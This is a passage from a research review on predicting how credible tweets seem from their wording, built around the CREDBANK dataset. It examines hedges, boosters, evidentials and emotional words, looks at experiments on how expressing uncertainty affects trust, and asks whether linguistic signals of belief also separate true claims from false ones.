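A correlation of −0.33 is modest, since its square shows that it explains only about 11% of the variation in Pca. Mitra and colleagues also predicted the average rating from bursts, peaks and combinations of the two, which explained 15.7% of the variation. Adding seven more features, including counts of question marks, hashtags and quotations, raised this only to 17.3%.

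The language model's 70% isn't comparable with the attention model's 15.7%. The attention model has only six terms for 1,138 events, so it has little room to fit the quirks of individual stories, and adjusting for the number of terms reduces its figure only slightly, to 15.3%. But Mitra and colleagues didn't report how well it would classify new events, and they once describe their measures as "devoid of any predictive power".

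They also leave open whether people return to a story because they are unsure about it, or come to doubt it because of repeated bursts of discussion. They favour the first explanation, in which uncertainty keeps people looking for more information, much as crowds mill about after an emergency warning.

Wording is available earlier than bursts, but Mitra didn't test how well the language model would do with only the first hour's posts. The model used word counts from all the tweets collected for an event, which could go back seven days.

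### Later work with CREDBANK and newer models

For a simpler prediction, Buntain and Golbeck kept only the CREDBANK events with the highest and lowest average ratings, roughly 15% at each end. They took the most retweeted tweet from each event, along with its replies. After removing tweets without replies, they had 115 highly rated threads and 95 low-rated ones.

Their program started with 45 features and repeatedly dropped the least useful one until the results stopped improving, which left 12. With those 12, it was right about 70% of the time, compared with 55% for always guessing the larger group. The area under its ROC curve was 0.72, which is the probability that it would rank a randomly chosen thread from the highly rated group above one from the low-rated group. Ranking at random would give 0.5.

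Buntain and Golbeck's 70% is higher than Mitra's 43%, but their task was easier. They used two classes instead of four and left out the events in the middle, which are the hardest to classify. Merging Mitra's four classes into two (Low with Moderate, and High with Perfect) in the reconstructed table gives an accuracy of 67%, against 62% for always guessing the larger group. Buntain and Golbeck also chose their features using the same threads they measured accuracy on, which probably makes their 70% somewhat too high.

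Few of the 12 features they kept involve the choice of words. Most are counts of punctuation, smiling emoticons, hashtags, user mentions and images, or details about the people posting, such as the age of their accounts. The program could also have used a score for subjectivity and another for positive or negative feeling, but neither was kept. This doesn't contradict Mitra's finding about subjective language, because a single score for a whole thread can't give different weights to different words.

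Other researchers have used the tweets in CREDBANK without the ratings. *Neural Language Model Based Training Data Augmentation* (2019) describes a system for detecting rumours early. Its developers took ELMo, a language model already trained on general text, and trained it further on about 6.2 million CREDBANK tweets so that it would handle the language of Twitter better. It became much better at predicting words in CREDBANK tweets it hadn't been trained on, but that test didn't measure whether it could predict the raters' credibility judgements.

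CREDBANK seems to have been little used as a test of credibility prediction. Srba and colleagues list datasets for credibility assessment along with the studies in their review that used each one, and they list none for CREDBANK. Their list covers work that combines several categories of signal, so CREDBANK may have been used in other studies.

Newer models have done much better than word counts on a related task. *Design and Evaluation of Deep Learning Models for Real-Time Credibility Assessment* (Kaufhold, Bayer and colleagues, 2021) compared several ways of scoring the credibility of single tweets. A small neural network that used hand-built features, such as the number of words, the sentiment and the author's follower count, was right about 66% of the time. BERT, a language model that interprets each word from its context, was right 86% of the time using only the text of the tweet. Adding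 the hand-built features to BERT raised its accuracy by only about one percentage point.

The gap suggests that counting words misses much of the information in a tweet's text. A model that uses context may pick up what each hedge applies to, which a word count cannot. BERT's lead was smaller on a larger collection that included machine-translated German tweets about COVID-19, where its accuracy from text alone fell to 78%.

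Kaufhold and colleagues, however, built most of their scores from existing true/false labels rather than measuring perceived credibility. They gave tweets labelled true a score of 1 or 0.9, tweets labelled false 0 or 0.1, and tweets labelled "unverified" 0.3. BERT was therefore learning mainly to predict veracity, so its 86% can't be compared directly with Mitra's 43%.

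## Which words raise or lower credibility, and do they cause the judgment?

Mitra writes in the thesis summary that hedges go with lower credibility and boosters with higher. But in the language model, nearly every kind of wording includes some words with positive weights, which indicate higher credibility, and others with negative weights. The balance can differ between original posts and replies.

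The table shows some of the larger weights. An asterisk stands for any ending, so "griev*" covers both "grieve" and "grieving".

| Kind of wording | Positive in posts | Negative in posts | Positive in replies | Negative in replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hedges** | appeared +0.26, depending +0.23 | indicates −0.18, from my perspective −0.15 | guessed +0.28, borderline* +0.27 | certain level −0.16, dubious* −0.12 |
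| **Boosters** | commits +0.16, guarant* +0.07 | without doubt −0.25, invariab* −0.13 | undeniable +0.36, shows +0.23 | implicit* −0.15 |
| **Evidentials** | tell +0.14, describe +0.05 | told −0.13, check −0.09 | declare +0.22, verify +0.05 | forgot −0.49, reckon −0.03 |
| **Modal words** | None | None | None | reportedly −0.53 |
| **Positive emotion** | eager* +0.28, wins +0.24 | yays −0.20, reassur* −0.20 | yay +0.47, convinc* +0.43 | grins −0.19, ha −0.07 |
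| **Negative emotion** | sucky +0.57, piti* +0.34 | careless* −0.31, lame* −0.19 | stink* +0.51, griev* +0.29 | woe* −0.63, smother* −0.57 |
| **Anxiety** | distraught +0.19 | vulnerab* −0.34 | distress* +0.24 | fear −0.15, petrif* −0.12 |

Words that mean almost the same thing can have opposite weights. In replies, "griev*" has a positive weight and "woe*" a negative one. Among the subjective words in posts, "darn" has a weight of +0.54 and "damn" has −0.38. Few readers would judge a story's credibility by whether someone wrote "darn" or "damn", so these weights probably reflect the particular events in the collection more than the words themselves.

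Rare words make this more likely. Mitra doesn't state the unit of the weights, but they can't be effects per use, because the number of retweets has a weight of −0.27 and a large event had thousands of retweets. The weights are probably per standard deviation, a measure of how much a count varies between events. If so, and if a phrase occurred only once in all 1,377 events, its count in that one event would be 37 standard deviations above average. A weight of −0.25 would then lower that event's score by about nine points, more than enough to change its class. Mitra doesn't report how many events contained phrases such as "without doubt" or "from my perspective", so a single story could account for some of the weights.

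### Hedges

Mitra reports that hedges lean towards higher credibility in posts and lower credibility in replies. The listed weights support only the claim about posts, where the positive weights for hedges add up to 0.90 and the negative ones to 0.44. In replies, the totals are 0.67 and 0.44, so hedges lean towards higher credibility there too. The lists leave out a few hedges that Mitra counted in the "mixed" category, such as "apparently", which has a weight of −0.11 in posts. Even so, the listed weights don't support the summary's claim that hedges go with low credibility.

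The program ignores context, so it counts "appeared" as a hedge both in "the man appeared to be armed" and in "the singer appeared on stage", where nothing is in doubt. If many of the posts with "appeared" were about concerts and television programmes, the word's positive weight would not come from hedging.

Experiments avoid this problem by showing different people the same text with and without hedges, but their results conflict. Erickson and colleagues (1978) found that more hedges made witness reports less credible, according to *Modeling Subjective Assessments of Guilt in Newspaper Crime Narratives* (Kreiss, Wang and Potts, 2020). *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025) describes a narrower effect found by Durik and colleagues (2008). Colloquial hedges such as "sort of" gave readers a worse impression of the communicator, but only among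 participants who scored lower on scientific reasoning. Professional hedges such as "may" did not have this effect. In several other experiments that Gretton and Mastroianni review, words such as "might" and "could" had no effect on trust in people making claims about cancer, vaccines or face masks.

Admitting uncertainty can raise credibility. In *Simplifying Science*, Jensen (2007) had 910 undergraduates each read one of five news articles about cancer research, edited to contain no uncertainty, a little or a lot. Participants trusted both the scientists and the journalists more when the article contained more uncertainty and attributed it to the scientists who had done the research. In a related 2008 article, Jensen found no change in how expert the scientists or journalists seemed. When researchers repeated the experiment in shopping malls, hedging by the scientists made the journalists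 seem more credible, but not the scientists, according to Gretton and Mastroianni.

Jensen's articles, however, described limitations of the research, such as a small sample, in addition to using words like "may". Gretton and Mastroianni treat this as a different kind of hedging because a stated limitation gives readers information about the evidence. Counting hedge words would miss most of these limitations.

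van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, compared several ways of expressing uncertainty. In their first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text that gave a number: the unemployed in the UK, the tigers left in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only the number. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000 unemployed, or a sentence saying that there was "some uncertainty" and that the number could be somewhat higher or lower. Average trust in the number was 4.52 without any uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence.

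Combining their four online experiments, van der Bles and colleagues found that a sentence stating that a number could be higher or lower reduced trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations, while a range reduced it by 0.15. The sentence had a smaller effect on trust in the number's source (0.21), and the range had almost none. Participants perceived similar levels of uncertainty whether the wording was "slightly", "somewhat" or "a lot" higher or lower.

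In the result most relevant to social-media posts, readers who were told that unemployment had fallen "by an estimated 116,000" trusted the number as much as those who saw it without "estimated", and didn't think it any less certain. Van der Bles and colleagues then tested the word with 1,531 readers of a live article on the BBC News website and again found no significant effect. Readers seem to overlook a single hedge that they are used to seeing in the news, but notice a whole sentence about uncertainty.

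Later studies also found that communicating uncertainty usually does little to reduce trust in the source. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) tested COVID-19 statistics on 10,519 people and found that giving a range might slightly reduce trust in the number but didn't affect trust in its source. In *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026) combined 28 studies, 23 of which had null results, and found no overall effect on trust in the source.

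These findings may not hold for CREDBANK, because its raters judged whether an event was real, not whether they trusted the people posting about it. A reader can trust a careful poster and still be unsure whether the event happened.

### Boosters, and whose certainty they express

In posts, "without doubt" has a weight of −0.25. In replies, "undeniable" has a weight of +0.36, the highest of any booster. Mitra suggests that emphasising a claim signals low credibility in a post but credible information in a reply.

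The difference makes sense if posts and replies serve different purposes. Someone who writes "without doubt" in a post is vouching for their own claim, perhaps because they expect others to question it. A reply of "undeniable" comes from a reader who has accepted the claim.

Many other reply words with sizeable weights also express a verdict. "Convinc*" (+0.43) and "agreed" (+0.28) are positive, while "liar*" (−0.16), "distrust*" (−0.12) and "dubious*" (−0.12) are negative. These weights indicate that when people on Twitter doubted a story, the paid raters tended to doubt it too. This is useful for prediction, but it is closer to comparing two groups' opinions than to measuring the effect of a writer's style. The raters' opinions may also not be independent of the replies, since the raters read search results that could include some of them.

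This interpretation doesn't fit every result. People who doubt a story often ask questions about it, but question marks had a weight of zero in Mitra's model, in both posts and replies.

In experiments, sounding certain has mixed effects. *From Delays to Densities* (Stokes, Sanker et al., 2024) cites earlier studies in which moderately confident statements seemed more credible, and others in which moderate confidence was more persuasive than very low or very high confidence. If that holds for posts, adding boosters might help a timid post but backfire in a confident one. A model that gives each booster a single fixed weight could not represent both effects.

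Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, isolated the effect of certainty words more cleanly, although they used AI-written explanations instead of social-media posts. Each of 800 participants read one explanation of a moral judgment about a pictured scene, and most of the explanations contained a deliberate error. The researchers varied only the certainty words. Hedged versions used words such as "might" and "seems", neutral versions used "likely", and confident versions used "definitely" or "without doubt".

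Confident wording reduced the odds that a participant would report an error by about 39% compared with the neutral wording. But participants agreed with the judgment, and said they trusted the system, about as much with either wording. If readers of posts behave the same way, a booster could make them less likely to look for mistakes without making them more convinced, and CREDBANK's question about accuracy would not detect that effect.

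Speakers who sound sure are persuasive at first but lose credibility when they turn out to be wrong, while trust in speakers who hedge holds up better, according to the studies reviewed by Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (2022), a randomised trial by Batteux and colleagues, found this pattern with announcements about COVID-19 vaccines. When participants learned that a vaccine was less effective than they had been told, their trust in the government representative fell less if the original announcement had acknowledged uncertainty. CREDBANK's raters judged each event within hours, usually too soon to capture this loss of trust.

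### Evidentials and "reportedly"

Among the evidentials in Mitra's results, "tell" has a weight of +0.14 in posts and its past tense "told" has −0.13. "Verify" is slightly negative in posts (−0.02) and slightly positive in replies (+0.05). The strongest word of this type is "reportedly" (−0.53 in replies), although Mitra's word lists class it as a modal word. It is the only modal word in the published results with any weight.

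"Reportedly" can describe the state of the evidence as much as the writer's attitude. People use it while a story rests on someone else's report and stop when officials confirm the story.

Naming a source can weaken a claim or support it. Kreiss and colleagues point out that "X reported" can distance the writer from a statement or offer X's report as evidence for it. In an invented example, "Police say the bridge is closed" does both, and readers who trust the police may find it more convincing than "The bridge is closed". Giving "say" one fixed weight would average over the two uses.

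Soni and colleagues (2014) studied this choice of verb in tweets where journalists quoted someone's claim. According to Mitra, the verb affected how factual people thought the claim was, but the identities of the journalist and the person quoted did not. The finding about identity conflicts with the experiment by Piccolo and colleagues, in which publisher and author were among the signals that contributed most. The verb result is not clear evidence of cause, because journalists probably choose "claims" for statements they doubt and "confirms" for those they have checked. Quotation in posts had a small negative weight (−0.097) in Mitra's model, which could have the same explanation.

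In a more direct test, Kreiss and colleagues (2020) collected 1,821 local news stories about crimes and had at least five people read each one. Readers rated how likely the suspect was to be guilty and how strongly the author believed in the suspect's guilt, then highlighted the words that influenced each answer. Words such as "allegedly" were more prominent in the highlights for the author's belief than in those for the reader's own view.

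An earlier study by Kreiss and colleagues also found that hedges such as "allegedly" changed what readers thought the author believed, but not how guilty they themselves thought the suspect was. CREDBANK's ratings record readers' own views of an event, so on this evidence a word like "allegedly" might have little direct effect on them. However, readers may treat "allegedly" as a legal formality in crime stories and take it more seriously in a stranger's tweet.

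### Emotional wording

Emotional words have some of the largest weights, but neither positive nor negative emotion consistently predicts high or low credibility. In posts, "sucky" (+0.57) is associated with high credibility and "careless*" (−0.31) with low. In replies, "yay" has a weight of +0.47, while "ha" and "heh", which people may use to mock an absurd story, have slightly negative weights.

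Mitra uses anxiety to explain both positive and negative weights. Words such as "catastrophic" and "calamity" (both +0.30 in posts) are associated with high credibility, which Mitra attributes to frightened people being more credulous. "Fear" in replies is associated with low credibility, which Mitra links to research on how people spread rumours to relieve anxiety. Either mechanism may exist, but because anxiety could explain a positive or a negative weight, neither weight is evidence for the theory. A simpler explanation for "catastrophic" is that large disasters get heavy news coverage, which makes them easy to confirm.

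There is less experimental evidence on emotional wording than on hedges. *Linguistic Patterns in Pandemic-Related Content* (Sikosana, Maudsley-Barton and Ajao, 2025) reports that Kreps and Kriner (2022) found people considered emotionally worded misinformation credible when it supported their existing beliefs, but not when it contradicted them. If emotional wording makes a claim more credible to some raters but not others, its average effect across a mixed panel could be close to zero.

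Sikosana and colleagues also cite Martel, Pennycook and Rand (2020) to explain why emotional misinformation seems credible. But Martel and colleagues varied the reader's frame of mind, by telling participants to rely on emotion or on reason while judging headlines, and did not vary the wording. A review by Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015), covering 127 studies and 27,372 people, found that messages designed to frighten had a moderate effect (0.29 standard deviations) on attitudes and behaviour. Those outcomes differ from belief, since a frightening advertisement can lead someone to buy a smoke alarm even if they already knew that houses catch fire.

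### When does expressing doubt reduce credibility?

Experiments may conflict partly because readers expect some speakers to be surer than others. Stokes and colleagues suggest this as one reason hedges weaken some arguments but improve trust in medical research. A witness who was in the room should know what happened, so "I think it was him" sounds weak, whereas a scientist who describes one small study without reservations may seem careless. Strydhorst and Landrum (2026) similarly propose, in *Too sure or not sure enough?*, that trust in science journalism depends on whether the uncertainty matches what a knowledgeable audience will tolerate.

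On Twitter, the same hedge could therefore help one poster and hurt another. "Apparent footage" may seem responsible when it comes from a news desk that has just received a video, but evasive when it comes from someone who claims to have filmed it. Mitra's model can't capture this difference because it adds up words across all the posts about an event, regardless of who wrote them.

People interpret the same hedge differently, and their interpretation can depend on the stakes. Ulmer and colleagues describe research in which people took "possible" to mean anything from a 17% to an 89% chance, with an average of 42%. In another study, people thought "possible" implied a higher probability when a doctor warned of deafness than when the doctor warned of insomnia, although the two were equally common. One explanation is that they expected the doctor to soften bad news.

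Prior belief may also matter, but the evidence is mixed. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, predicted that admitting uncertainty would reduce trust more when the evidence agreed with what people already believed. People who welcome a finding have little reason to want it qualified. By contrast, van der Bles and colleagues found that people with positive and negative attitudes to immigration responded the same way to uncertainty about migration figures. The two tests differ, though, because researchers cannot tell from someone's attitude to immigration whether a particular figure is higher or lower than that person expected.

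Topic made no meaningful difference in van der Bles and colleagues' first experiment. But all three topics were numbers from an official report, where readers probably expect some margin of error. Breaking news about a shooting or a celebrity's death differs because it is often unclear whether the event happened.

Credibility also depends on whether one person is unsure or several people disagree. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (2019) reviews a study in which sources lost credibility when half the experts asserted a link between aluminium and Alzheimer's disease and half denied it. The sources were seen as more credible when all the experts agreed that the answer was uncertain. Tweets about a disputed event resemble the first case, since some people assert the story and others reject it. CREDBANK's raters read streams of such tweets, which may be why "contradict"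 (−0.44) and "dispute" (−0.10) have negative weights in posts while many ordinary hedges do not.

### Three explanations for the same correlation

Suppose that events with more uses of "reportedly" have lower credibility ratings. This could happen for three reasons:

- **Wording shapes judgment.** Raters see the word and become less sure of the event.
- **Doubt shapes wording.** The event is unconfirmed, so posters write "reportedly", and raters are unsure because they know or discover that it is unconfirmed.
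- **The type of event shapes both.** People write about crimes more cautiously than about football matches, and raters find crimes harder to confirm.

The last explanation can hold even when the poster has no doubt about the event. Ulmer and colleagues note that speakers hedge more when the consequences are serious and when they want to be polite. A poster who is certain a neighbour committed a crime may still write "allegedly". At the other extreme, "wins" has a weight of +0.24 in posts, probably because it often marks a sports result that anyone can look up.

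Mitra's model can't separate these explanations, partly because it doesn't control for the type of event. Mitra acknowledges that a message's author or source may also affect its credibility, but argues that the language may already reflect many such influences. If so, this helps the model predict ratings, but it also means that the weight on a word may include the effect of who tends to use it.

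Each explanation predicts something different in three possible tests:

| Explanation | Change the wording of the posts about an event | Have raters judge a neutral summary without seeing the posts | Compare only events of the same type |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wording shapes judgment** | Ratings change | Original wording no longer predicts ratings | Wording still predicts ratings |
| **Doubt shapes wording** | Ratings stay the same | Original wording still predicts ratings | Wording still predicts ratings |
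| **Type of event shapes both** | Ratings stay the same | Original wording still predicts ratings | Wording no longer predicts ratings |

Of these tests, only changing the wording directly measures the effect of wording. Researchers would randomly assign raters to versions of the same posts, for example with and without "reportedly", so that only the edit could explain any difference in ratings. The edit must not change the claim itself. Replacing "police say a man was shot" with "a man was shot" removes an evidential, but it also removes the evidence that the report came from police.

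Having raters judge an event from a neutral summary, without seeing the posts, would test whether the posts' wording predicts ratings even when raters can't see it. CREDBANK's workers already wrote event summaries, so part of the material exists. Raters would have to agree not to look the event up, or they would find the original posts. Comparing events of the same type would take less work, since it needs only a label for each event in CREDBANK, but it would leave few events in each group.

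More than one explanation is probably true, and the importance of each may vary by word. Experiments suggest that a single familiar hedge has little direct effect on belief, so doubt about the event or the type of event probably explains much of the link between a word like "reportedly" and credibility judgments. The evidence for a direct effect is stronger for whole sentences about uncertainty. In van der Bles and colleagues' experiments, such sentences reduced trust even though the number being reported stayed the same.

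A credibility score needs only a correlation between wording and readers' judgments, so it could work under any of the three explanations. Which explanation is right would matter once posters learned how the score worked. If wording merely reflects doubt about the event, a poster could improve the score by deleting "reportedly" without making readers any more certain.

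## Do the same signals separate true claims from false ones?

A signal may be associated with whether people believe a claim, whether the claim is true, both or neither. To find out, researchers can compare how often claims with and without the signal are believed and how often they are true. Few researchers have made both comparisons on the same posts. Most of the evidence comes from separate studies of belief, truth and lying, which often also differ in topic, platform and type of writer.

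### Training on belief, testing on truth

Buntain and Golbeck came closest to a direct test. They trained one model on CREDBANK's crowd ratings and another on the journalists' verdicts in PHEME, then tried both on political stories that BuzzFeed News had fact-checked. BuzzFeed had checked Facebook posts, so Buntain and Golbeck searched Twitter for the headlines of the most shared stories from left-wing and right-wing pages and kept up to three of the most retweeted posts for each headline. That gave them 35 threads, 15 "mostly true" and 20 "mostly false".

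| Training data | Accuracy | Area under the ROC curve | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CREDBANK (crowd ratings)** | 65.3% | 0.74 | 0.09 |
| **PHEME (journalists' verdicts)** | 34.1% | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| **Both together** | 51.0% | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| **None (always guessing "mostly false")** | 57.1% | 0.50 | |

The evidence is weak for Buntain and Golbeck's conclusion that crowd ratings offer a useful and cheaper way to sort true stories from false ones. The model trained on crowd ratings was right for about 23 of the 35 threads, while always guessing "mostly false" would have been right for 20. None of the results was statistically significant, and the threads weren't independent because they came from at most 20 headlines.

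The journalist-trained model did worse than chance, scoring 0.37, which means it tended to rank false stories above true ones. Reversing its answers would give 65.9% accuracy, slightly higher than the crowd-trained model's. Signals that indicate true claims in breaking news might indicate false ones in partisan headlines, but with so few threads, the result could also be due to chance.

The two models shared three features: smiling emoticons, hashtags, and images or video. The emoticons were among PHEME's ten best features, but not among the seven in its final model. None of the three is a hedge, booster or evidential. PHEME's other features included first- and third-person pronouns and the share of replies that disagreed with the original post.

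Buntain and Golbeck think the crowd-trained model did better because PHEME's journalists and CREDBANK's crowd workers understood "accuracy" differently. The journalists waited until the facts had emerged and could consult outside evidence, so they judged whether a story was true, while the crowd workers judged how believable it seemed. Buntain and Golbeck argue that believability drives sharing on Twitter, so the crowd's ratings better match the stories that spread there.

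That might explain how well a model predicts sharing, but BuzzFeed's labels record whether a story was true. A model of believability could predict those labels only if the true stories also looked more believable. Buntain and Golbeck acknowledge that differences between the datasets could have affected the results and propose a better test, in which crowd workers and journalists rate the same threads.

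### Certainty over the life of a rumour

In *Veracity Computing from Lexical Cues and Perceived Certainty Trends*, Reichel and Lendvai (2016) studied how wording changes as the facts about a rumour come in. They used tweets from the PHEME dataset about three crises: a shooting in Ottawa, a siege at a café in Sydney and the crash of a Germanwings airliner. Journalists had settled all 45 claims in the study and marked the tweet that resolved each one.

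Reichel and Lendvai counted four kinds of words in each tweet: knowledge words ("confirm", "official"), report words ("say", "source"), belief words ("apparent", "perhaps") and doubt words ("deny", "wrong", "not"). A tweet's score for each kind was that kind's share of the total count of these words. One tweet, for example, repeated a police statement that a photo of an arrest was "NOT related" to the Sydney operation. It contained two report words ("say" and "photo") and one doubt word ("not"), so it scored 2/3 for report and 1/3 for doubt.

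Crowd workers rated how certain each tweet's author seemed. Authors seemed less certain when a larger share of their words expressed doubt (correlation −0.39) and slightly more certain when a larger share expressed knowledge (0.14). Belief words, which include many hedges, had no significant correlation with perceived certainty.

Doubt words were more common for claims that proved false, and they increased more when those claims were resolved. The frequency of belief words did not differ significantly between true and false claims. In these rumours, then, contradicting a claim was a sign that it was false, but hedging it was not.

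Reichel and Lendvai also trained a program to classify 39 claims as true or false. It was right 74% of the time, compared with 67% for always guessing "true", a difference of about three claims. The program also used the tweet that resolved each claim and the tweets that followed, which an early-warning system would not have. Once police have said that a photo is "NOT related", for example, the word "not" is part of the verdict, so it can't count as a prediction.

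An earlier analysis of the full PHEME collection by Zubiaga and colleagues (2016), which Reichel and Lendvai cite, found that people sounded about equally certain before and after a claim was settled, whether it proved true or false. The two studies may disagree because Zubiaga and colleagues used people's ratings of certainty, while Reichel and Lendvai estimated certainty from words. If Zubiaga and colleagues are right, a false rumour sounds as certain as a true one in the hours when a warning would be most useful. One early tweet about the Germanwings crash, which began "Now hearing 148 passengers + crew on board", scored 0.9 out of 1 for certainty, although the plane was carrying 150 people.

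### Lies, inventions and honest mistakes

The literature on the language of lying is much larger. *Are computers effective lie detectors?* (Hauch, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues, 2015) combined 44 studies in which software counted words in truthful and deceptive accounts. The table gives some of its results, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Difference | Higher in |
|---|---|---|
| **Variety of content words** | 0.48 | Truthful accounts |
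| **Total number of words** | 0.24 | Truthful accounts |
| **Exclusion words, such as "except"** | 0.24 | Truthful accounts |
| **Tentative words, such as "perhaps"** | 0.13 | Truthful accounts |
| **Certainty words** | Not significant | |
| **Anxiety words** | Not significant | |
| **Negations** | 0.15 | Deceptive accounts |
| **Anger words** | 0.27 | Deceptive accounts |

Hauch and colleagues expected liars to sound less certain, but liars used slightly fewer tentative words than people telling the truth. If word use follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen truthful account would contain more tentative words than a randomly chosen deceptive one only about 54% of the time. The researchers suggest that liars may avoid such words for fear of seeming less credible, although they know of no direct evidence that liars do this.

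Liars do seem more uncertain to listeners than truth-tellers do. The difference was 0.30 standard deviations in a 2003 meta-analysis by DePaulo and colleagues, which Hauch and colleagues cite. Some of that impression may come from voice and manner, which readers of a tweet can't observe.

Several differences between liars' and truthful accounts were smaller in typed accounts, which are the closest to social-media posts. Liars' accounts were shorter by 0.33 standard deviations when handwritten, but by only 0.10 when typed. Hauch and colleagues are "rather skeptical" that computers can detect lies from word counts. They suspect one reason is that most programs ignore context.

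These studies also measure whether the writer is honest, not whether the claim is true. Someone who passes on a false rumour may believe it and would then have no reason to write like a liar, so even a perfect lie detector would miss many false posts.

In *The Language of Fake News*, Grieve and Woodfield (2023) studied deliberate deception by Jayson Blair, a reporter who fabricated stories for The New York Times. They compared 28 of his real articles with 36 that the newspaper's inquiry identified as fake. Because Blair wrote both sets for the same newspaper, differences between authors or publications can't explain the results.

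For each of 49 grammatical features, they compared every real article with every fake one and calculated:

Cliff's delta = (pairs where one type scores higher − pairs where the other does) ÷ all pairs

Here are some of the results, with the size of each delta and the type of article that scored higher:

| Feature | Cliff's delta | Higher in |
|---|---|---|
| **Average word length** | 0.56 | Real articles |
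| **Emphatics (words that add emphasis)** | 0.41 | Fake articles |
| **Suasive verbs, such as "decide" and "propose"** | 0.30 | Real articles |
| **"Will" and "would"** | 0.22 | Real articles |
| **Downtoners, such as "almost" and "nearly"** | 0.18 | Fake articles |

Grieve and Woodfield conclude that Blair wrote more densely and with more conviction when he was telling the truth. By conviction they do not mean the use of emphatics, because his fake articles contained more of these words, which strengthen a statement, as well as more downtoners, which weaken it. The clearest contrast was in how he introduced what people had told him. "Says" appeared 56 times in the fake articles and once in the real ones, where he normally wrote "said".

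Grieve and Woodfield count 28 of the 49 features as showing a real difference, using a threshold of 0.147. With this number of articles, about 15 features would pass by chance even if none were related to truth. The result for emphatics is well beyond chance and held up when they looked only at articles about the Washington sniper attacks. The result for downtoners is close to the threshold and did not hold up in those articles. The differences may also reflect Blair's own habits rather than those of people who invent news in general.

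### Findings that change with topic and platform

Larger collections of misinformation give conflicting results even on a feature as basic as reading difficulty. UC Riverside's *Searching for the Truth* (2026) summarises a study of 92,112 articles, in which misinformation took less mental effort to read than factual journalism. On social media, however, Sikosana and colleagues compared 7,588 false COVID-19 stories with 10,700 general posts about COVID-19 and 5,787 posts about monkeypox, and found that the false stories were harder to read. The false stories also had few exclamation marks and contained fear-related and persuasive words more than twice as often.

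Neither comparison establishes whether the same signals separate true claims from false ones. Sikosana and colleagues took their false stories from fact-checking organisations and the other posts mainly from social media, so part of the difference may be due to the kind of text. Their list of fear-related and persuasive words had only eight entries, including "crisis", "warning" and "disaster", which are common in accurate reports of an epidemic.

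Results also conflict within a single subject, such as health. *Linguistic indicators for predicting the veracity of online health rumors* cites two studies in which health rumours contained fewer first-person pronouns and one in which they contained more. It also reports that rumours generally contain fewer numbers. But in *Identifying Misinformation About Unproven Cancer Treatments on Social Media*, numbers and expressions of certainty were signs of misinformation, while tentative language was a sign of accuracy.

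The cancer result seems to support the idea that false claims sound too sure. That result probably depends on the subject, since treatments rarely work for everyone and careful people say so, whereas they can report a football score without hedging. In *Arabic Fake News Detection Based on Textual Analysis*, participants who made up news articles often used hedges, intensifiers and words of assurance together, much as Blair combined emphatics with downtoners.

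Negation is more consistent. It was slightly more common in the deceptive accounts that Hauch and colleagues analysed, and *Characterizing the Prevalence of Obesity Misinformation, Factual Content, Stigma, and Positivity* found more of it in false statements about obesity on Reddit than in factual ones. *Variation between credible and non-credible news across topics* (2024) cites another study in which people used more negation when lying in English. False claims often deny something widely accepted, but corrections also contain negations ("the photo is not from Sydney"), so a program that counts "not" could flag both the rumour and its correction.

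Replies are no more dependable. In *Identifying and Understanding User Reactions to Deceptive and Trusted Social News Sources*, Glenski, Weninger and Volkova (2018) used a program to classify 10.8 million tweets and 6.2 million Reddit comments responding to 467 news sources. Twitter users questioned disinformation sources less often than trusted ones, and expressed appreciation for disinformation sources more often. When the researchers looked only at clickbait, conspiracy and propaganda sources, the pattern reversed. On Reddit, people questioned deceptive sources slightly more often than trusted ones.

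One likely reason for the Twitter result is that people who respond to a disinformation account often already agree with it. CREDBANK's events attracted a broader public. A model that learned from CREDBANK to treat enthusiastic replies as a sign of credibility could therefore give a disinformation account a high score.

### Words that earn trust

In *A Computational Approach to Perceived Trustworthiness of Airbnb Host Profiles*, Ma, Neeraj and Naaman (2017) compared the language that readers trust with the language that goes with trustworthy behaviour. Crowd workers read only the text of 4,180 Airbnb host profiles and rated how capable, well-meaning and honest each host seemed.

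Hosts who mentioned family, friends and other people seemed more trustworthy, and so did hosts with shorter profiles who mentioned work. Ma and colleagues suggest that these details make a stranger seem more real. But in other studies they cite, borrowers who used more social language in loan applications were more likely to default, and online daters whose photos were less accurate used more work-related words.

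Ma and colleagues didn't measure whether the Airbnb hosts were trustworthy. A borrower who mentions family in a loan application may be appealing for sympathy, so the mention may mean something different there than in a host's profile. The comparison shows that trusted language can go with untrustworthy behaviour, but it doesn't show that this happens on Airbnb. There is a similar mismatch for tentative words, which made the shortest profiles seem less trustworthy even though Hauch and colleagues found slightly more of them in truthful accounts.

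The next table sorts the signals by the two comparisons. The evidence in each row comes from different settings, so the last column is a rough guide.

| Signal | Belief or trust | Truth or honesty | Goes with |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Contradiction ("dispute", "deny")** | Lower ratings in CREDBANK | More common in false rumours, especially once resolved | Both |
| **Social words** | Higher trust on Airbnb | More loan defaults | Belief, but possibly the reverse of truth |
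| **Negation** | Almost no help in predicting CREDBANK ratings | Slightly more common in lies and some misinformation | Mainly truth |
| **Hedges and tentative words** | Mixed | Slightly more common in truthful accounts, with exceptions | Neither reliably |
| **Boosters and certainty words** | Mixed | No difference in lies, but more common in cancer misinformation | Neither reliably |

### How closely do crowds match fact-checkers?

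A score trained on crowd ratings can track the truth only as well as the crowd does. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen et al., 2021) compared crowd ratings with those of professional fact-checkers on 207 news articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking. Three fact-checkers researched each article, while 1,128 crowd workers rated articles from the headline and opening sentence alone. The average rating of a small crowd, balanced between Democrats and Republicans, correlated with the fact-checkers' average about as well as the fact-checkers' ratings correlated with one another.

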